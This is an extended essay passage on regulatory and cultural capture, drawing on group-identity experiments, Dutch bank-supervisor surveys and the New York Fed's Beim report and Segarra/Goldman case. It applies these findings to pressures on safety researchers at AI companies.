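The model's weakness is that someone explaining a decision after the fact can nearly always find an identity that fits it. The model makes real predictions only if researchers measure identification separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

A hypothetical example shows what such a prediction looks like. A supervisor has found a weakness in a bank's accounts and has to decide whether to issue an adverse finding, a formal statement that the bank has fallen short. The supervisor issues it if

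5 + 4p > 8s

where s is identification with the industry and p is identification with the supervisory profession, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers are invented. The 5 stands for the evidence and the other ordinary reasons to act. The term 8s is the discomfort of acting against people the supervisor thinks of as "us", and 4p is the satisfaction of doing what a good supervisor does.

| Industry identification (s) | Professional identification (p) | 5 + 4p | 8s | Adverse finding |
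|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Issued |
| 0.8 | 0 | 5.0 | 6.4 | Withheld |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 7.4 | 6.4 | Issued |

The bank's accounts are the same in every row. With no professional identification, the supervisor stops issuing the finding once s reaches 0.625. If the evidence were worth 9 instead of 5, the supervisor would issue it at any value of s, because 8s cannot exceed 8. Identification changes decisions only when the evidence is weak enough to be outweighed, which is one reason Kwak expected cultural capture to matter most on complex questions.

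### Painting preferences and Swiss platoons

Chen and Li studied how much belonging to a group affects people's behaviour when the group has almost no meaning. Their 562 participants were mostly students at the University of Michigan. In the main version of the experiment, participants looked at pairs of paintings, one by Paul Klee and one by Wassily Kandinsky, and said which they preferred without knowing the artists. Chen and Li then divided them into a Klee group and a Kandinsky group. Participants had ten minutes to chat online with their own group about who had painted two more pictures, and then shared out tokens between other participants. Finally, they played a series of games for real money, deciding how to treat anonymous partners from their own group and from the other group.

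When participants divided tokens between a member of their own group and a member of the other, at no cost to themselves, they gave their own group's member more, by about a third of the total. In the games, where being generous or vindictive could cost them money, they were 18.6 percentage points more likely to reward a partner's good behaviour if the partner was in their own group, and 12.8 points less likely to punish bad behaviour. Making punishment a dollar more expensive reduced it by 32 points, so a shared taste in painters reduced punishment about as much as a 40-cent increase in its price.

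Assigning people to groups at random worked as well as sorting them by taste. The online chat made people report more attachment to their group but clearly changed their behaviour in only one of 24 games.

Participants varied a lot around these averages. In the main version, only 39% treated the two groups differently in the games at all. Kranton and Sanders (2017), in *Groupy versus Non-Groupy Social Preferences*, suggest that bias may depend more on individual propensities than on the history or nature of the division between groups. If so, two supervisors with the same career and contacts could differ widely in how strongly spending time with people in the industry affects them.

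Most of the bias came from caring less about outsiders. Chen and Li ran some sessions without any groups, and estimated how much weight people gave to the earnings of a partner who was earning less than they were. The weight was 0.43 without groups, 0.47 for a partner in the same group and 0.32 for a partner in the other group. This suggests that an official who identifies with bankers might be quick to dismiss consumer advocates without being especially kind to bankers. That is a large extrapolation from a token game, but studies of favours to industry would miss such an effect.

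Goette, Huffman and Meier, in *The Impact of Group Membership on Cooperation and Norm Enforcement*, studied groups whose members interacted socially outside the experiment. The Swiss army randomly assigns new officers to platoons for four weeks of joint training. Random assignment matters because people who choose their own groups may already be alike, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of belonging. The officers spend almost the whole working day with their platoon. In the third week, 228 of them took part in the experiment.

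In the first game, each officer had 20 points and could keep them or pass them to an anonymous partner, which doubled them. Two officers who both passed their points did better than two who both kept them, but each could do better still by keeping his own. Of those paired with someone from their own platoon, 69% passed the points, compared with 50% of those paired with someone from another platoon. The army mailed the payments after the platoons had broken up, so nobody could expect a favour in return.

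The officers also predicted that 57% of their own platoon would cooperate but only 41% of another platoon, and this difference in expectations statistically accounted for the whole difference in behaviour. This fits the idea that membership works through trust, the part of the mechanism most relevant to a supervisor deciding whether to believe a bank. However, Goette and colleagues could not rule out that the officers simply cared more about their comrades and assumed that everyone else did too.

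In a second game, other officers could deduct points from a player who had kept his. Contrary to the theory, officers punished members of their own platoon just as heavily as outsiders. But they punished selfishness more heavily when the victim was from their own platoon.

*The Impact of Social Ties on Group Interactions* (Goette, Huffman and Meier, 2012), a follow-up, explains part of the disagreement with the American results. It compared the platoons with 230 other trainees grouped only by the last digit of their social security number. Trainees in these arbitrary groups went easier on their own selfish members, as Chen and Li's participants had, but platoon members, who had lived and worked together, did not. One explanation the paper discusses is that real ties make people feel more for a cheated comrade. It warns against assuming that groups with real social ties behave like arbitrary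 ones.

The Swiss results are a serious problem for a simple version of cultural capture, in which closeness to the people one oversees always leads to leniency. The problem is less serious when the victims are strangers to the overseer. In the army game, the wrongdoer's victim could be a comrade. When a bank misleads its customers, the supervisor has usually never met those customers but may see the bank's managers every week. The results suggest that closeness can make an overseer stricter or more lenient, depending on whose losses the overseer cares about.

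### What Dutch supervisors reported

In *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) studied professional bank supervisors rather than people playing games. Both authors worked at De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, which checks the soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds. They sent an anonymous electronic survey to all supervisory staff there and at the Autoriteit Financiële Markten, which oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The sample contained 254 supervisors.

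Respondents rated six statements measuring their identification with the financial sector, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult", and another was about whether they usually say "we" rather than "they" when they talk about the sector. Four more statements measured professional identification, such as whether being a supervisor was an important part of who they were and whether they felt strong ties with other supervisors.

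Respondents scored an average of 3.2 for identification with the sector and 4.5 for identification with the profession. The typical respondent therefore leaned towards disagreeing that they belonged to the financial sector, which doesn't match the picture of supervisors who think of themselves as bankers. The study is about differences between respondents, some of whom identified with the sector much more than others.

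The supervisors had worked in finance for an average of 4.9 years before taking up their role, and those who had worked there longer identified with the industry more. The association was small, with about six extra years in finance associated with less than a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale. It also has more than one explanation, since people who take to finance are likely to stay in it longer.

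In Veltrop and de Haan's regression, respondents who had supervised for longer identified slightly more with the sector, and the association was statistically significant. This seems to contradict their conclusion that identification neither fades nor grows during a supervisor's time at the agency. Supervisors could have come to identify with banks through years of contact with them. The same pattern could also appear if those who identified least with the industry left first, or if older and younger recruits differed.

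The survey measured performance by how far respondents agreed with statements such as "adequately completes assigned duties". Supervisors who identified more with the financial sector scored lower (standardised coefficient −0.17) when Veltrop and de Haan held professional identification and several other factors constant. The raw correlation was only −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. The adjustment matters because supervisors who identified more with the financial sector also tended to identify more with their profession (correlation 0.40), and professional identification went with higher scores. The result therefore compares supervisors who feel equally attached to their profession. It does not mean that those who felt close to finance performed noticeably worse overall.

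In the Dutch data, the industry's pull also appeared weaker for supervisors who identified strongly with their profession. Among those one standard deviation below average in professional identification, supervisors who identified more with finance reported worse performance. Among those one standard deviation above average, there was no clear link. The formula above leaves out this effect, because in it professional identification only adds weight on the other side.

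All of this rests on a doubtful measure of performance. Confidentiality prevented Veltrop and de Haan from linking answers to managers' evaluations, so they asked supervisors to rate themselves as their boss would. These ratings averaged 6.1 out of 7 and correlated only weakly (0.17) with the formal yearly evaluations that respondents reported. Several respondents refused to report theirs. Asking for the boss's view may reduce self-flattery, but supervision is then judged by the boss's standards. If an agency's managers had absorbed the industry's outlook, a lenient supervisor could expect their praise, and the survey would record capture as good performance.

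The paper nevertheless describes former industry employees as more lenient, although it did not measure leniency. Supervisors can neglect assigned duties because they are poorly organised or bored, as well as because they sympathise with bankers. Veltrop and de Haan do address the objection that putting every question in one survey can create false correlations, pointing out that this kind of error cannot produce the buffering pattern. That is a fair defence of the statistics, but a supervisor's guess at the boss's approval is still not evidence of how the public fared.

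A later study, *Supervising Your In-Group?*, addressed the main gap by measuring leniency as the outcome. Veltrop and co-authors combined an experiment with a survey of supervisors at two Dutch financial agencies. Supervisors who identified with the financial sector were more lenient. Earlier experience in finance made supervisors more lenient indirectly, through this identification, and the effect was weaker among those with a strong professional identity.

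This is the best support for Kwak's identity mechanism so far, because it involves real supervisors and the behaviour capture theory is about. It would be more convincing if other researchers found the same in another country. Leniency can also be correct, as when a former banker recognises that a suspicious-looking practice is harmless.

### Inspectors who work for private firms

*Mitigating ingroup bias in regulatory firms* (Park, Lee and Hahl, 2025) also examines the buffer outside public agencies, among inspectors at firms that check whether other companies follow the rules. Carnegie Mellon University's examples of such firms are accountants who audit company finances, social auditors who look for child labour or unsafe workplaces, and garages that test car emissions.

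Park and colleagues argue that inspectors place unwarranted trust in clients who share a salient characteristic with them, and therefore inspect them less strictly. They examined whether this changes with professionalism, by which they mean identifying with the profession and adopting its standards as one's own. Inspection as a profession values objectivity and impartiality, so a committed inspector can rely on those values rather than on a feeling of kinship when deciding how closely to look. The paper presents professionalism as a way to mitigate the bias.

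The study extends the idea to an in-group that does not come from a past career in the client's industry, so a firm could not avoid the problem just by refusing to hire former insiders. The inspectors also work for private firms with clients, so they resemble AI safety insiders more than Dutch civil servants do. But unlike AI safety insiders, they don't belong to the company they inspect.

### Which group is "us" for a safety researcher?

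In the Dutch survey, supervisors' identification with their employer averaged 4.8, higher than their identification with either the profession or the financial sector. Those who identified more with their employer also reported somewhat better performance. This loyalty is mostly harmless at a supervisory agency, because the agency exists to supervise. If safety researchers at AI companies feel the same loyalty, it could do harm, because their employer is the organisation whose systems they examine. This is an inference from one survey of a different kind of worker.

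A safety researcher can have at least three other identities: a person committed to making AI safe, a member of a research field, and a member of the public who would suffer from a disaster like anybody else. These need not compete. In the Dutch survey, people who identified strongly with one group tended to identify strongly with the others, and a researcher may sincerely feel attached to all of these. When a difficult decision comes up, it matters most which identity is salient.

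The company has practical advantages in that contest. Within three weeks, the Swiss officers preferred to spend their free time with their new platoon, although 80% already knew people in other platoons. Working on problems together strengthens such ties, and safety researchers do this with their colleagues all day. In an experiment by Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman, which Chen and Li describe, a team label alone did not overcome self-interest, but tasks such as joint problem-solving increased cooperation.

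Rivalry may strengthen the bond further. *Group Membership, Competition, and Altruistic versus Antisocial Punishment* (Goette, Huffman and colleagues, 2010) reports experiments with 525 Swiss officers in which competition between groups made members cooperate even more with their own side. AI companies compete for customers, staff and technical leadership. A researcher who thinks rival laboratories are careless may come to see a release as a success for "us". At a university, the same researcher might have seen only a model with certain test results.

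Commitment to the mission should make a safety researcher more willing to report a danger, even when the report is unwelcome, unless the researcher has come to equate the mission with the company's success. In Akerlof and Kranton's terms, that belief changes the prescription for a safety researcher, meaning the norm for how someone with that identity should behave. Helping to get a model released can then feel like what a safety researcher ought to do.

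Membership of the public is the identity closest to the purpose of a safety researcher's job, but probably the one the researcher thinks about least often. The Swiss officers were strictest when the victim belonged to their own group. The victims of a dangerous AI system would include the researcher's family and friends, which ought to encourage strictness. But those victims are hypothetical when the researcher makes the decision, while a colleague who has worked for months towards a launch is sitting across the table. The researcher might therefore be stricter about a fault that would embarrass the company than about one that would harm strangers.

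That leaves the research field, the nearest equivalent to the supervisory profession in the Dutch studies. It has members in rival companies, universities and government, so in principle it could give a researcher a standard that does not come from the employer. But a professional identity can protect against capture only if it sets standards of conduct. A bank supervisor works under a statute and has formal powers that a good supervisor is expected to use, and an auditor can lose a licence. AI safety researchers need no licence, and no professional body can expel them for approving a release too easily. They also disagree about basic questions of conduct, including whether a person worried about AI should work for a leading AI company.

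A researcher could therefore identify strongly with the field and still get little guidance from it. In the formula, weaker guidance would lower the number in front of p, because that number represents how firmly the profession demands a finding. With s at 0.8 and p at 0.6, the supervisor issued the finding because 7.4 is more than 6.4. If the profession's demand were half as firm, 4p would become 2p and the left side would fall to 6.2. The supervisor would then withhold the finding, even though their attachment to the profession had not changed.

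Safety researchers at different AI companies share some norms. In July 2025 Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, and Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly criticised Elon Musk's company xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without documentation of its safety testing. Marks complained that xAI had departed from the practice of other major laboratories, which is how a member of a profession talks about a breach of its standards. Barak said that the criticism was not about competition, which may well be true, but both men were criticising a rival, so the norm and loyalty to their employers both favoured speaking out. A better test of such norms as a buffer against that loyalty would be whether researchers apply them when their own company breaks them.

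Safety frameworks could give researchers firmer prescriptions, but the vaguer clauses offer little to appeal to in an argument with colleagues. The companies also write these frameworks and can revise them. The Dutch supervisors' professional duties came from outside the banks, so a bank could not simply change a standard it disliked. Until AI safety has standards set outside the companies, identifying with the profession, however strongly, will probably protect researchers less than it appears to have protected the supervisors.

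## Deference to status and the wish to stay on good terms

People also give way to those outside their own group whom they look up to or will have to deal with again. Kwak's other two mechanisms, status and relationships, cover these cases, and both can affect a supervisor who feels no kinship with bankers.

### Expertise, wealth and glamour

Some deference is sensible. It makes sense for a patient who can't read a scan to believe a radiologist, and it may make sense for a supervisor who has never priced a complicated security to listen to someone who has. Kwak distinguishes this from deference to diffuse status, which comes from stereotypes about kinds of people rather than from relevant skill. Wealth and fame can both give someone diffuse status. He borrows an example from Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, who describe a society where great turtle hunters are listened to more than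 other people, although skill at catching turtles is no evidence of skill in politics.

The economists Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel tested how little it takes to give someone a status advantage. They gave participants a trivia quiz and then named some of them "stars". Participants thought the stars had earned the title in the quiz, but the choice was in effect random. The participants then played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Players offered more to stars than to others.

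This behaviour may not be pure deference. Players may have thought that people who are good at quizzes deserve more, or are more likely to turn down a low offer. Kwak replies that status in one area would still be affecting behaviour in an unrelated one, which is all his theory needs. Further experiments, some of them with Philip Grossman and William Zame, largely remove the problem. Participants could see that chance alone had decided who had high status, and high-status players still did better in the market that followed.

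Capture is about whose positions officials adopt, though, and people can treat someone generously without believing them. An experiment on charitable giving by Cagri Kumru and Lise Vesterlund comes closer to testing this. When a high-status participant donated first, low-status participants were likely to copy the donation. High-status participants were less likely to copy a low-status donor. In a similar game run by Eckel, Enrique Fatas and Rick Wilson, players tended to imitate a high-status player and responded more when that player punished them. But a follower could copy a gift without changing their opinion of the charity, so the experiments are better evidence of how status affects what people do than of how it affects what they believe.

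Kwak offers two explanations for why people copy those with higher status. They may treat what a high-status person does as a kind of instruction, or they may want some of the status for themselves. A supervisor who feels instructed might give way while the banker is present but return to their own view afterward. One who wants to share the banker's standing has a reason to hold the banker's opinions everywhere, because holding them is a sign of sophistication.

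This second idea comes from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that elites use taste to set themselves apart. Kwak applied it to finance in *Pierre Bourdieu, Tim Geithner, and Cultural Capital*, a 2009 post on the blog The Baseline Scenario. He wrote that opening museums to everybody does not end the distinction, because it depends on knowing how to talk about the paintings. Similarly, he argued, fluency in modern finance set apart the people who understood why Wall Street mattered, and anybody who doubted its importance could look like a mere populist.

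### Where finance got its prestige

Banks had nearly every kind of status before 2008. Officials in New York and Washington saw firsthand how much bankers and traders earned, and the press mostly treated finance as a source of economic growth. From the late 1980s onward, novels, memoirs and films such as *The Bonfire of the Vanities*, *Liar's Poker* and *Wall Street* made traders glamorous, even when the portrayal was critical.

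Recruiters from the big firms told students at top universities that finance attracted the best and brightest. By Kwak's account, financial firms at the peak hired 40% of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work. Philanthropy made the industry more respectable. Sanford Weill, who created Citigroup, gave several hundred million dollars to Cornell University, which named its medical school after him. He also chaired the board of Carnegie Hall. Famous economists also gave the industry's methods academic prestige.

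None of this measures what supervisors felt. The most direct testimony about their feelings is in the Senate Banking Committee's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (2015), the record of a November 2014 hearing. Senator Sherrod Brown quoted a Fed supervisor on the country's largest bank, which had been earning four to five billion dollars a quarter. With that much money coming in, the supervisor said, "it is very hard to challenge". But profits are also evidence about whether a bank is sound, at least for the moment. The supervisor's mistake may have been less awe than an assumption that the profits would last.

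Kwak uses Timothy Geithner, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) before he became Treasury secretary, as an example of status and friendship working together. The *New York Times* reviewed Geithner's calendar for 2007 and 2008 and found many meals, coffees and charity board meetings with leading bankers, and seven mentions of the Four Seasons. It also found that he had quickly turned down an approach about running Citigroup, and it saw no sign that he had traded favours for personal gain. In The Baseline Scenario, Kwak concluded that Geithner had probably absorbed a view of the economy with Wall Street at its centre.

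A calendar of meetings can't show whether an official has adopted the views of the bankers he met. An anonymous commenter, who claimed to have attended Geithner's briefings as a junior employee at the Fed, recalled that Geithner would put Wall Street's opinions to the Fed's economists to make them explain their own thinking. The commenter thought Geithner was steeped in those opinions, but a boss who wanted to check what bankers had told him would have done the same.

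Another reader suggested in a blog comment that earlier heads of the New York Fed, who had already had successful careers in finance, might have been harder to impress. In the Dutch surveys, however, supervisors with longer careers in finance identified more with the industry. If former bankers are also less impressed by bankers, hiring them increases identification with the industry but reduces deference to status, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

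### Being watched by people one will meet again

In November 2009 the US Treasury invited a group of bloggers to meet its officials. One of them, the finance writer Steve Randy Waldman, wrote afterwards that he had felt flattered and grateful, and had left more sympathetic to the officials than when he arrived: "In other words, I have been corrupted, a little." Kwak, who went to a similar meeting the following March, notes that the bloggers got no material benefit except cookies and that the Treasury did not pay anyone's expenses.

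Meeting people can provide good reasons to think better of them. Waldman called his reaction corruption because he saw a conflict between what an institution requires and the ordinary human impulse to repay kindness. He argued that people resist plainly immoral choices, so corruption is most likely when the tempting choice is also the kind one. His account is one person's introspection about one meeting, but he had no job or money at stake, so it is a clear example of a relationship influencing someone's judgment without material incentives.

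The pressure should be stronger the more easily the other person can see what one does and the more often the two will meet. In a trust game run by the economist Steven Tadelis, people cooperated less when their partners could not see how they had behaved. Tadelis reshuffled the pairs at random, so participants had little to gain from building a reputation and apparently just cared what a stranger would think of them.

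Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti found both conditions among supermarket cashiers. A cashier's productivity depended on that of the cashiers directly behind her, who could watch her work, unless their shifts rarely overlapped with hers. She was probably not just copying a faster technique, because the colleagues who influenced her were behind her. Kwak infers that she cared about the opinion of people who could see her and whom she would have to work with again.

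In the supermarket, this pressure helped the employer because people who are being watched move toward whatever the watchers value, and the watching cashiers valued a colleague who did her share. A supervisor stationed inside a bank has at least two audiences, the bankers and the other supervisors, who want different things. Gary Charness, Luca Rigotti and Aldo Rustichini found that players behaved more aggressively in front of their own group and more deferentially in front of another group. If the same holds for supervisors, they would be tougher on a bank with agency colleagues in the room than when meeting its executives alone. Geithner often met bankers alone. Earlier presidents typically had senior staff present, according to a former general counsel of the New York Fed quoted in the *Times* and cited by The Baseline Scenario, though the stated purpose was to prevent later disputes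 about who had said what.

Consumer groups could in principle build relationships with officials too, but Kwak argues that they rarely match the industry, because financial officials already share more friends and former colleagues with bankers and because companies have the staff to keep turning up after public attention moves on. Early in 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the agency that regulates derivatives, said it had held 475 meetings in five months while writing new rules. He thought more than 90% were probably with large institutions or corporations.

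### What David Beim found at the New York Fed

The best-documented case of these pressures in bank supervision is the New York Fed, which oversees several of the largest American banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to find out why it had failed to see the crisis coming. Beim had a team of eight senior staff and permission to ask anybody anything. He interviewed dozens of employees on the understanding that the report would stay secret.

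In his 27-page report, Beim described the institution's own culture as the obstacle. According to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, he wrote that a number of people believed supervisors had paid "excessive deference to banks" and so had been less aggressive in finding and following up problems. Examiners, the staff who inspect banks, were afraid to contradict their bosses. Managers sought consensus through many layers of review, and findings got weaker on the way up. Risk specialists complained that the "relationship managers" assigned to each bank acted as gatekeepers for it.

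In a footnote to his report, Beim quoted a supervisor who had told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." By his account, senior officials asked him to remove the quote, apparently because it embarrassed them, and he refused. He gave the report to Dudley, who thanked him but never mentioned it to him again. Hardly anybody noticed the report when the commission investigating the crisis published it in 2011 among hundreds of other documents.

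Beim, who had unusual access, attributed part of the deference to a natural wish to stay on good terms with people one sees every day. Kwak describes his relationship mechanism in almost the same words. The report describes deference both to the banks and to superiors inside the New York Fed. In his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Beim treated the two as one habit and said that people at the Fed "march like an army". But they are separate problems, because an examiner who softens a finding to please a boss defers to the bank only if the boss wanted it softened for the bank's sake.

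### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra as one of a new group of specialist examiners and placed her inside the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She was a lawyer with more than 13 years of experience helping banks follow rules. Worried by what she saw, she secretly taped about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in September 2014.

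Many of the recordings concern Goldman's deal with the Spanish bank Santander. European authorities were demanding that banks hold more capital, and Santander reduced the amount it needed by moving some of its shares in its Brazilian subsidiary to Goldman. Goldman agreed to return the shares after a few years in exchange for a fee. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, put the fee at $40 million. Goldman told the team about the deal on a Friday afternoon in January 2012, and it closed that Sunday.

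Silva called the deal "legal but shady" because he thought it made Santander look healthier than it was. He told his team he wanted to keep Goldman nervous, but he also told Segarra that the New York Fed's general counsel had "reined me in" to keep the Fed from asserting powers it did not have. Segarra then found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get the New York Fed's "no objection". When the supervisors met Goldman's executives, one executive said the clause was only for Goldman's benefit, and the supervisors moved on.

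Afterwards an examiner worried that they had pushed too hard. He suggested telling Goldman not to mistake "our inquisitiveness" for criticism, so that it would keep disclosing such deals. Segarra heard this as fear of upsetting the bank. Banks have to provide whatever information the New York Fed requests, so the examiner needed Goldman's goodwill less than he seemed to think. But supervisors have to know about a deal before they can ask about it, and in this case Goldman had told them.

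Dudley defended the outcome to the Senate Banking Committee. He said that his staff had checked with the Bank of Spain, which had no objection, and that the New York Fed's lawyers had judged the deal legal. He also said that the parties had disclosed the deal publicly and that it posed no serious threat to Goldman's reputation. He added that the New York Fed had made Goldman correct any impression that the regulator had approved the deal.

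Segarra's main task was to find out whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, as Fed guidance recommended. She concluded that it did not. According to meeting minutes reported by ProPublica, a Goldman executive had told supervisors there was no single policy. Segarra compared Goldman's documents with the policies of Barclays and Morgan Stanley, which were detailed and firm-wide. In March 2012 she presented her finding to fellow specialists stationed at other large banks. She and another examiner who was there said the group agreed with her.

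In May, Silva wrote to her that Goldman's published code of conduct had a section on conflicts of interest, so her repeated claim that the firm had no conflicts policy at all was debatable or plainly wrong. The code covered employees' personal interests but gave no guidance on conflicts arising from the firm's own deals. Two compliance experts told ProPublica that the code would not meet the Fed's guidance.

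Silva and his deputy then spent about 40 minutes trying to change her mind. Silva asked why they could not say that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy and had to improve it dramatically. Segarra said that she could not agree professionally, but would accept being overruled by her superiors after she had submitted her finding. Silva fired her about a week later, on 23 May 2012, telling her that the New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability not to substitute her own judgment for everybody else's.

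### The replies and the lawsuit

The New York Fed (2014) responded on the day of publication that it "categorically rejects" the allegations about its supervision. It said it had dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance, and that it had taken her concerns about Goldman seriously and passed them up to senior staff. It also pointed out that she had no earlier experience as an examiner and had demanded $7 million to settle her claim. Goldman said it had long taken a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest, and that Segarra had applied for jobs there three times without success. She recalled four interviews and said she had applied to most of the top banks.

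At the Senate hearing, Dudley disclosed that a committee of senior Fed officials, most of them from outside New York, had also concluded that Goldman had a policy. That makes it harder to blame the conclusion on a few people who had grown close to one bank. But Segarra never appeared before the committee, and the New York Fed would not tell ProPublica whether the committee had seen her evidence or when it reached its decision.

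Segarra sued the New York Fed and three of its employees in October 2013. The law she relied on protects bank examiners who provide information about a "possible violation of any law or regulation" or a few other kinds of wrongdoing, such as gross mismanagement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed the case in *Carmen Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al* (2014). The judge held that "law or regulation" does not cover advisory guidance. The judge also held that refusing to change a finding is not the same as providing information, although being asked to change it could be evidence of why an employer fired someone.

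She lost again in September 2015. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed in *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y* (2015) that she could not sue her three colleagues personally, and called one of her arguments "frankly quite silly". The court's short order of the same day, *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015), upheld the dismissal of her claim against the New York Fed itself. Neither court decided why the New York Fed fired her or whether she was right about Goldman, because at this stage of a lawsuit courts assume the alleged facts are true and ask only whether the law would offer a remedy.

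### What the case shows about motive

The recordings show supervisors worrying about Goldman's reaction and pressing a colleague to soften a finding. They are weaker evidence that the supervisors did so because they admired or liked Goldman. Silva sounds more like a critic of the bank than a friend. He told his team how disappointed he had been in 2008, when Goldman's executives at first resisted contributing to a rescue of Lehman Brothers. He also described feeling physically sick with fear as the crisis spread, and invited his colleagues to push back if the memory was distorting his judgment. By Segarra's account, he worried that customers would leave Goldman if they learned how poorly it handled conflicts of interest. A supervisor with that memory could go easy on a bank, even one he disliked, because he feared another panic.

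In the meeting where he pressed Segarra for a milder finding, he explained his position by describing his standing with colleagues. He had called the Santander deal fraudulent, the New York Fed's lawyers had thought this absurd, and afterwards, he said, "I didn't get taken seriously". He feared losing the argument about conflicts of interest in the same way. If he meant this, he wanted the milder finding because he thought it would survive internal review, and he was deferring to the Fed's lawyers, even though Goldman benefited.

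There are explanations other than deference. Honest people could disagree about whether a set of scattered documents counts as a policy. Some colleagues found Segarra abrasive, and ProPublica heard her interrupt people on the tapes, including her bosses, although another former examiner called her a breath of fresh air. Norbert Michel of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, asked the Senate Banking Committee whether a regulator should be able to stop a deal just because it dislikes it, even if the bank is following the rules. Beim gave some weight to material motives, mentioning the hope of a much better-paid job at a bank alongside fear of superiors and the need for bankers' cooperation.

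The advice Segarra received from her manager, Johnathon Kim, is perhaps the most revealing part of the recordings because he meant it kindly. He praised her hard work and told her he never questioned her knowledge, but he thought she was too "transactional" and not "relational" enough. He said she used the word "definitely" a lot and ought to have a consensus behind her before using it. This rule can help a bank even when nobody favours the bank, because if strong statements need general agreement and weak ones do not, the statements that reach senior officials will tend to be weak.

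The tapes come from one examiner who had a stake in the dispute, so they can't establish how common this was. Robert Hockett, a law professor who had worked at the New York Fed, told the senators that he had heard strikingly similar stories from friends there and at the Fed in Washington. He also said that he tended to befriend contrarians, so his sample was skewed.

Broader surveys give a more mixed picture. The Fed's own review found that 95% of the staff it interviewed felt able to raise differing opinions, according to beSpacific. *Opportunities Exist to Increase Employees' Willingness to Share Their Views* (2016), a report by the Fed's inspector general, used a questionnaire completed by 737 supervision employees at ten regional Reserve Banks. When asked whether it was safe to speak at their Reserve Bank, 71.8% responded favourably. Other questions about sharing views with management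 got less favourable responses. Staff who held back feared retaliation in performance reviews, thought nothing would happen, or felt they had to be completely confident before they spoke. That last reason closely resembles Kim's advice. But all of these questions were about speaking up to management, so they don't measure how far anybody deferred to a bank.

### Eminent colleagues and familiar faces in AI

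Examiners at the New York Fed faced pressure from the bank they supervised and from their own bosses at the Fed. Safety researchers inside AI companies face both kinds of pressure from a single organisation, their employer. The evidence below comes from regulators and experimental subjects, so applying it to these researchers is an inference.

The leading AI companies have the strongest models, far more computing power than most universities and much of the field's prestige. Many of the people there deserve deference on some questions. A scientist who designed a model's training knows a lot about how the model came to behave as it does, and a safety researcher should listen. But the scientist has no special knowledge of how much risk the public ought to accept, or of whether a rival company would be more reckless. The turtle hunters are a warning against treating authority on one kind of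 question as authority on the other. Commercial success can mislead in a similar way. A product that hundreds of millions of people use is clearly useful, but its popularity is poor evidence about the risk of a rare disaster, just as a bank's quarterly profits were poor evidence about the risk of a fall in house prices.

Both conditions in the cashier study are likely to hold for a safety researcher. Colleagues will often know who raised the objection that delayed a launch, and they will still be there next week. Waldman felt pressure to be polite after a single meeting with strangers, whereas a researcher may have shared lunches and late nights with the launch team for a year. But other safety researchers are watching too, and if they would think less of someone who let a weak test pass, the same wish for approval would make the researcher stricter. A safety researcher who sits with the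 product team should therefore feel more pressure to agree than one who sits mainly with other safety researchers.

The wish for consensus may be a greater danger than friendship. Suppose an evaluator writes that a model can help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. A reviewer asks whether the tests prove that, and the sentence becomes "shows some ability to assist". Another reviewer adds that existing tools offer similar help. Each edit may be defensible, and nobody has asked for a favourable report, but the people who decide on the release now read something milder than the evaluator believes. An evaluator who lost the argument over the previous model might propose the mild wording without being asked, as Silva did, to be taken seriously next time.

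In both cases the evaluator's private opinion did not change. Silva still believed the Santander deal was improper after the lawyers had stopped him, and Segarra never accepted that Goldman had a policy. Status and relationships therefore better explain why people keep quiet or soften their words than why they sincerely agree. If a company's researchers say publicly that a release was safe, these pressures are a reason to wonder whether some privately disagree, as well as whether the company has won them over.

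Segarra lost her claim partly because she had reported a breach of guidance, and the statute covered only law and regulation. A safety framework that an AI company wrote for itself is even further from law than a letter from the Fed. A researcher who reports a breach of it could be similarly unprotected, unless a statute makes the framework binding or directly protects warnings about danger.

Documented cases of researchers giving way are hard to find, because dropping an objection in a meeting leaves no public trace. Open criticism is easier to find, but it is not always a test of these mechanisms. For example, Barak and Marks criticised xAI over Grok 4, but neither worked with the people responsible.

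Sometimes the safety researchers have the higher status. Several of Anthropic's founders worked on AI safety before they started the company, and a researcher elsewhere may be better known than the managers who run the product. In such cases the status experiments predict the reverse of capture, with product staff copying the safety researcher's caution and minding that person's disapproval more than a junior evaluator's. Hockett similarly told the Senate Banking Committee that contrarians at the New York Fed would need real standing there, or colleagues would treat them as "lovable eccentrics".

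High status for safety work does not protect junior members of a safety team from pressure to defer. If a celebrated safety researcher has already approved a release, a new evaluator who wants to raise doubts has to contradict a boss who is also an expert on the question. Deferring will look reasonable, and often it will be, but if the researcher has made a mistake, the people best placed to notice it will be reluctant to say so.

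## Shared models and borrowed judgment on hard questions

People who find a question too hard to judge directly can defer to an eminent colleague or adopt the concepts and measurements that experts already use. The second is the cognitive part of the theory, and it can readily produce sincere agreement. A supervisor who assesses a bank's risks only with the bank's own model may never develop the kind of doubts that Silva still had about the Santander deal.

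People can rely on a number instead of judging something directly, just as they can rely on an expert's reputation. Buiter's concept of cognitive capture, in which officials absorb the industry's view of reality, is broader because it includes the ideas people use to interpret the evidence they receive.

### What value-at-risk measures

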